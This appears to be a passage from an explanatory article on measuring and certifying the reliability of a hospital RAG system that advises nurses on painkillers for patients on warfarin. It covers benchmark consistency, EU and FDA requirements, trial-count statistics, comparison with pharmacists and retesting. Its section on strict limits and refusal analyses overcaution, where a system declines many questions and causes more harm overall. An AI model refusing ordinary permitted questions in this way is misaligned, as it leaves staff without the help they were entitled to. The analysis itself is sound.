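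Newer models were more accurate but not always more reliable. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA, the benchmark with open-ended research tasks. Reliability also depended heavily on the type of task. GPT-5.5's overall consistency was 0.84 on customer-service tasks but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

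The study recommends minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves a trial, but gives no numbers. In engineering, reliability is the probability of working without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition does not yet fit AI agents because it requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known distribution of tasks and fixed operating conditions, none of which a general agent has.

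A hospital's RAG system is much narrower, so its operator can supply all three. A pharmacist can define which answers are dangerous, the search log shows what nurses ask, and the operator can record the versions of the index, prompt and model. This makes the safety engineers' approach more practical here than for an agent that browses the whole web.

### Results from newer models

Later models still succeed on some runs of a task and fail on others. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran several models eight times on each of its auditing tasks. The table divides the tasks by outcome.

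| Model | Average success | Passed all eight runs | Passed some runs | Passed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 63% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% | 46% | 36% |

Two runs of the same task had different outcomes about 18% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5 and 30% for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra was steadier than Claude Opus 5.5 on the software tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026). It earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5, although Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on more tasks (47 against 36). An operator therefore cannot meet a reliability requirement by choosing a model with a good record on other kinds of tasks.

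Models can get perfect results on simple tasks. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 extracted facts from technical datasheets and passed all 25 checks in every repeat. This is encouraging for RAG, where much of the work is copying facts from documents. But passing 25 different checks is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 11% on similar ones.

### What the law requires

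Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust to an "appropriate" level, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and how they measured it, but the article sets no numerical minimum. A RAG system would be high-risk if it counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment, but may not be if it only helps staff find a guideline.

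Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so operators need to check the current text for the date that applies.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also leaves the reliability threshold to the manufacturer. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for evidence that a device performs well enough for its intended use and for plans to monitor it, but sets no general limit on disagreement or dangerous answers. An FDA advisory committee discussed generative devices in November 2024, but such committees cannot set binding limits. Some software for clinicians does not count as a device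 if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A RAG system that shows the guideline passage comes closer to meeting this condition than one that shows only an answer.

### A requirement based on consequences

Without a legal number, the hospital can work backwards from the harm it is willing to tolerate:

highest acceptable rate of dangerous answers = tolerable uncaught dangerous answers per year ÷ (queries per year × chance that a dangerous answer goes uncaught)

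Suppose nurses ask the system 10,000 questions a year about painkillers for patients on warfarin. The pharmacist defines an answer as dangerous if it permits a drug the guideline forbids, or leaves one off the list of drugs to avoid. The hospital decides it can tolerate one uncaught dangerous answer a year on average. To be cautious, it assumes a nurse will act on any dangerous answer nobody catches.

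| Chance that someone catches a dangerous answer | Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 50% | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 300 |

The system can be allowed to give a dangerous answer to one query in 1,000 if a pharmacist reviews every order and catches 90% of these errors. Without the review, the limit is one in 10,000. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) similarly notes that 90% accuracy may be suitable for a tool that assists a person but inadequate for one that acts alone.

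The share of wrong answers that pharmacists catch matters as much as the system's reliability, and the hospital should measure it instead of guessing. It could plant a few wrong answers in a training exercise and count how many the pharmacists notice. If they catch 80% instead of 90%, twice as many errors reach patients. The share may also fall over time, because people check less carefully when a system is nearly always right. A pharmacist who works from the same outdated guideline as the system will not catch errors that come from that guideline.

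A dangerous-answer rate of 1% may sound low, but if each of 100 independent queries has a 1% chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

With 10,000 queries a year, the hospital reaches 100 queries in less than four days. By the same calculation, its target of an average of one uncaught dangerous answer a year means a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. For a 95% chance of a year without any, the acceptable rate would be about 20 times lower, or one query in 20,000 even with the pharmacist's review.

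The 63% figure is correct only if the queries fail independently. If 1% of questions always get a dangerous answer and 100 nurses ask the same question, there is a 99% chance that none of them gets dangerous advice and a 1% chance that all 100 do. The average number of dangerous answers is one whether or not the failures are independent, but the hospital may consider it worse if they are not.

The hospital should set its limits before anyone sees the results, because otherwise it may be tempted to accept whatever rate the system achieves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting limits in advance for financial agents, and also keeps its measures separate instead of combining them into one score.

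### What proof costs

If the true rate of dangerous answers is d, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − d)ⁿ. Supporting a rate below d with 95% confidence requires enough trials without a dangerous answer to bring this chance down to 5% or less. That takes 299 trials for d = 1% and 2,995 for d = 0.1%, or approximately 3 ÷ d.

A single dangerous answer raises the number of trials needed to support a rate below 0.1% to about 4,700, and a second raises it to about 6,300. The tester has to choose the number of trials and the permitted number of dangerous answers in advance, because adding trials until the results look good would give bad systems extra chances to pass.

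A system that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing a test of 3,000 queries that allows no failures. To have a 90% chance of passing, it needs a true failure rate of about one in 28,000. A developer who expects a system's failure rate to be only slightly below the limit should therefore plan a longer test that permits a few failures.

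After a failed test, the developer will want to fix the problem and try again. The second attempt needs new questions, because the developer may have fixed the system only for the questions that failed. Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence, because a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test but a 19% chance of passing at least one of four.

At the earlier prices of 10 cents per run and $2 per question with a verified answer, a test with 3,000 different questions would cost about $6,300. If a pharmacist's work raised the cost per question to $20, the test would cost about $60,000. Without the pharmacist's review of orders, the hospital would need ten times as many questions, so improving the review may be cheaper than proving that the system does not need it.

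Grader errors also affect what the test can prove. If the grader misses 10% of dangerous answers, a test that seems to show a dangerous-answer rate below 0.1% shows only that the rate is below 0.11%. If the grader also wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, people have to check about 30 false alarms in 3,000 answers before they can call the test failure-free.

### Thirty reruns of ten questions

If a system always gives a dangerous answer to 5% of questions, a random sample of 300 different questions will almost certainly include at least one of them. Running ten random questions 30 times each is a much cheaper way to get 300 answers, but there is a 60% chance that the ten include none of those questions, in which case no number of reruns will reveal the problem.

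If none of ten questions gets a dangerous answer, we can be 95% confident only that at most 26% of questions always fail. Reruns help detect intermittent failures. If one of the ten questions fails on 5% of runs, rerunning it 30 times has a 79% chance of producing at least one failure.

For average scores, a standard formula shows how much repeated runs are worth. If a test runs each question m times and the single-run coefficient is ρ, then:

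equivalent number of independent trials = total runs ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports results from a Claude Sonnet model that ran 87 agent tasks five times each. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so ρ is 0.78. With this value, running each of ten questions 30 times gives only about as much information as 13 independent trials. ρ could be quite different for rare dangerous answers, so 13 is an illustration and not a figure for the hospital to use.

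To get independent trials, the tester can draw queries at random from the search log, keeping the nurses' wording, and run each draw through the whole system once. A common question may be drawn several times, which is fine because nurses also ask it often. The result applies to future queries as long as nurses keep asking the same kinds of questions. Rare but dangerous questions may hardly appear in the sample, so they need a separate test with their own limit.

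A fixed menu is an exception, because the test can cover every question. If nurses use the hospital's 200 menu questions equally often, 15 independent runs of each give 3,000 valid trials for estimating the average rate of dangerous answers. But a question that gets a dangerous answer on 10% of runs adds only 0.05 percentage points to that average, and there is a 21% chance that none of its 15 runs will produce one.

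### Comparison with human experts

Pharmacists also make mistakes and do not always agree, which is a good reason to measure the current process before setting the limit. If the people a system replaces give dangerous answers 0.5% of the time, rejecting the system for missing a limit of 0.1% would make little sense. The hospital can give pharmacists the same questions as the system, under normal time pressure, and have graders score both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them.

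Comparing the system with pharmacists takes many answers when error rates are low. If pharmacists answered 3,000 questions and 15 answers were dangerous, their rate would be 0.5%, but the 95% interval would run from about 0.3% to 0.8%. A hospital with fewer answers may not be able to tell whether the system is better or worse than its pharmacists.

A pharmacist and a RAG system with the same error rate can also pose different risks. A pharmacist can ask about the patient's kidneys or admit to being unsure, and two pharmacists will often make different mistakes. A RAG system can repeat the same mistake on every ward until someone notices. The hospital could therefore cap the system's average error rate at the human rate and set a stricter limit for errors that the system repeats.

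If people use the system in addition to asking a pharmacist, the fair comparison is between the pharmacist alone and the pharmacist with the system. If the system's answers lead pharmacists to overlook errors they would otherwise have caught, the combination could be worse than the pharmacist alone, even if the system has a lower error rate than pharmacists do.

### Strict limits and refusal

If the only requirement is a limit on dangerous answers, a system can meet it by declining every question. The nurse still has to decide what to do, and may guess or rely on memory.

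Suppose nurses choose a dangerous drug 1% of the time when the system declines to answer. The table compares two settings for 10,000 queries, before the pharmacist's review.

| | Strict setting | More permissive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 3,000 | 500 |
| Dangerous decisions after a refusal | 30 | 5 |
| Rate of dangerous answers when the system answers | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Dangerous answers | 7 | 19 |
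| Total | 37 | 24 |

The strict setting has half the rate of dangerous answers but leads to more danger overall. It would be safer if every declined question went to a pharmacist who made almost no errors. The hospital therefore has to count what happens after a refusal and require that a minimum share of questions get a correct and complete answer. For urgent questions, it should also count a slow referral as a failure.

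Meeting the minimum for useful answers does not justify relaxing the limit on dangerous ones. If no setting satisfies both, the system is not ready for these questions, although the hospital could still use it for others, such as which page of a manual to consult.

### Retesting after release

A failure-free test applies only to the version the hospital tested. A new language model, embedding model or prompt can change almost any answer, so the hospital should repeat the full test after such a change. US law allows the FDA to approve a plan for certain changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer then doesn't need a new application for each change, but it still has to test the changes as the plan describes.

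An index update usually affects fewer questions. The operator can repeat the searches for all the test queries, which takes little compute, and compare the new retrieval snapshots with the saved ones. If the passages and their order are the same and nothing else has changed, the old results remain valid. The system needs to generate new answers only where they differ. If searches vary between runs even with the same index, the operator has to compare several snapshots per query, since a single comparison would flag questions the update did not affect.

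A growing collection may also make answers less stable. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* found that 55% of themes changed between runs of Claude Fable 5 with 100 customer comments, 62% with 1,000 and 73% with 5,000. The last figure comes from only nine pairs of runs, so the trend is uncertain, but it is a reason to repeat the stability test when the collection has grown a lot.

The tester should compare the two versions question by question rather than by average score. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 computer tasks in each of two identical runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had different outcomes. A hospital can blame an update only for changes beyond the normal variation between identical runs, but any new dangerous answer needs investigation.

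Questions from earlier tests are useful for this comparison, but they become weaker evidence of reliability over time because developers tend to fix the errors they know about. Each full test therefore needs a new random sample from the search log.

Some changes happen without the operator's knowledge, for example when a provider updates its model. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST based on workshops and a review of 87 papers, describes broad agreement that testing has to continue after release, but lists how often to test as an open question. One way to decide is to start from the tolerable harm rate. A pharmacist who reviews 60 random answers a week will have checked 3,120 after a year, enough to support a rate below 0.1% if none is dangerous and the system stays the same.

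A weekly review of sixty answers would be slow to detect a sudden problem. If an update raised the dangerous-answer rate to 1%, the review would have only a 45% chance of finding a dangerous answer in the first week. The hospital should therefore also run a fixed set of high-risk questions every day and record the dangerous answers that pharmacists catch during normal work. Pharmacists should catch about nine a year at the permitted rate of 0.1%, so five in one month would be a strong sign that something has changed. A long period without reports is harder to interpret, because the system may have improved or the pharmacists may have stopped checking.
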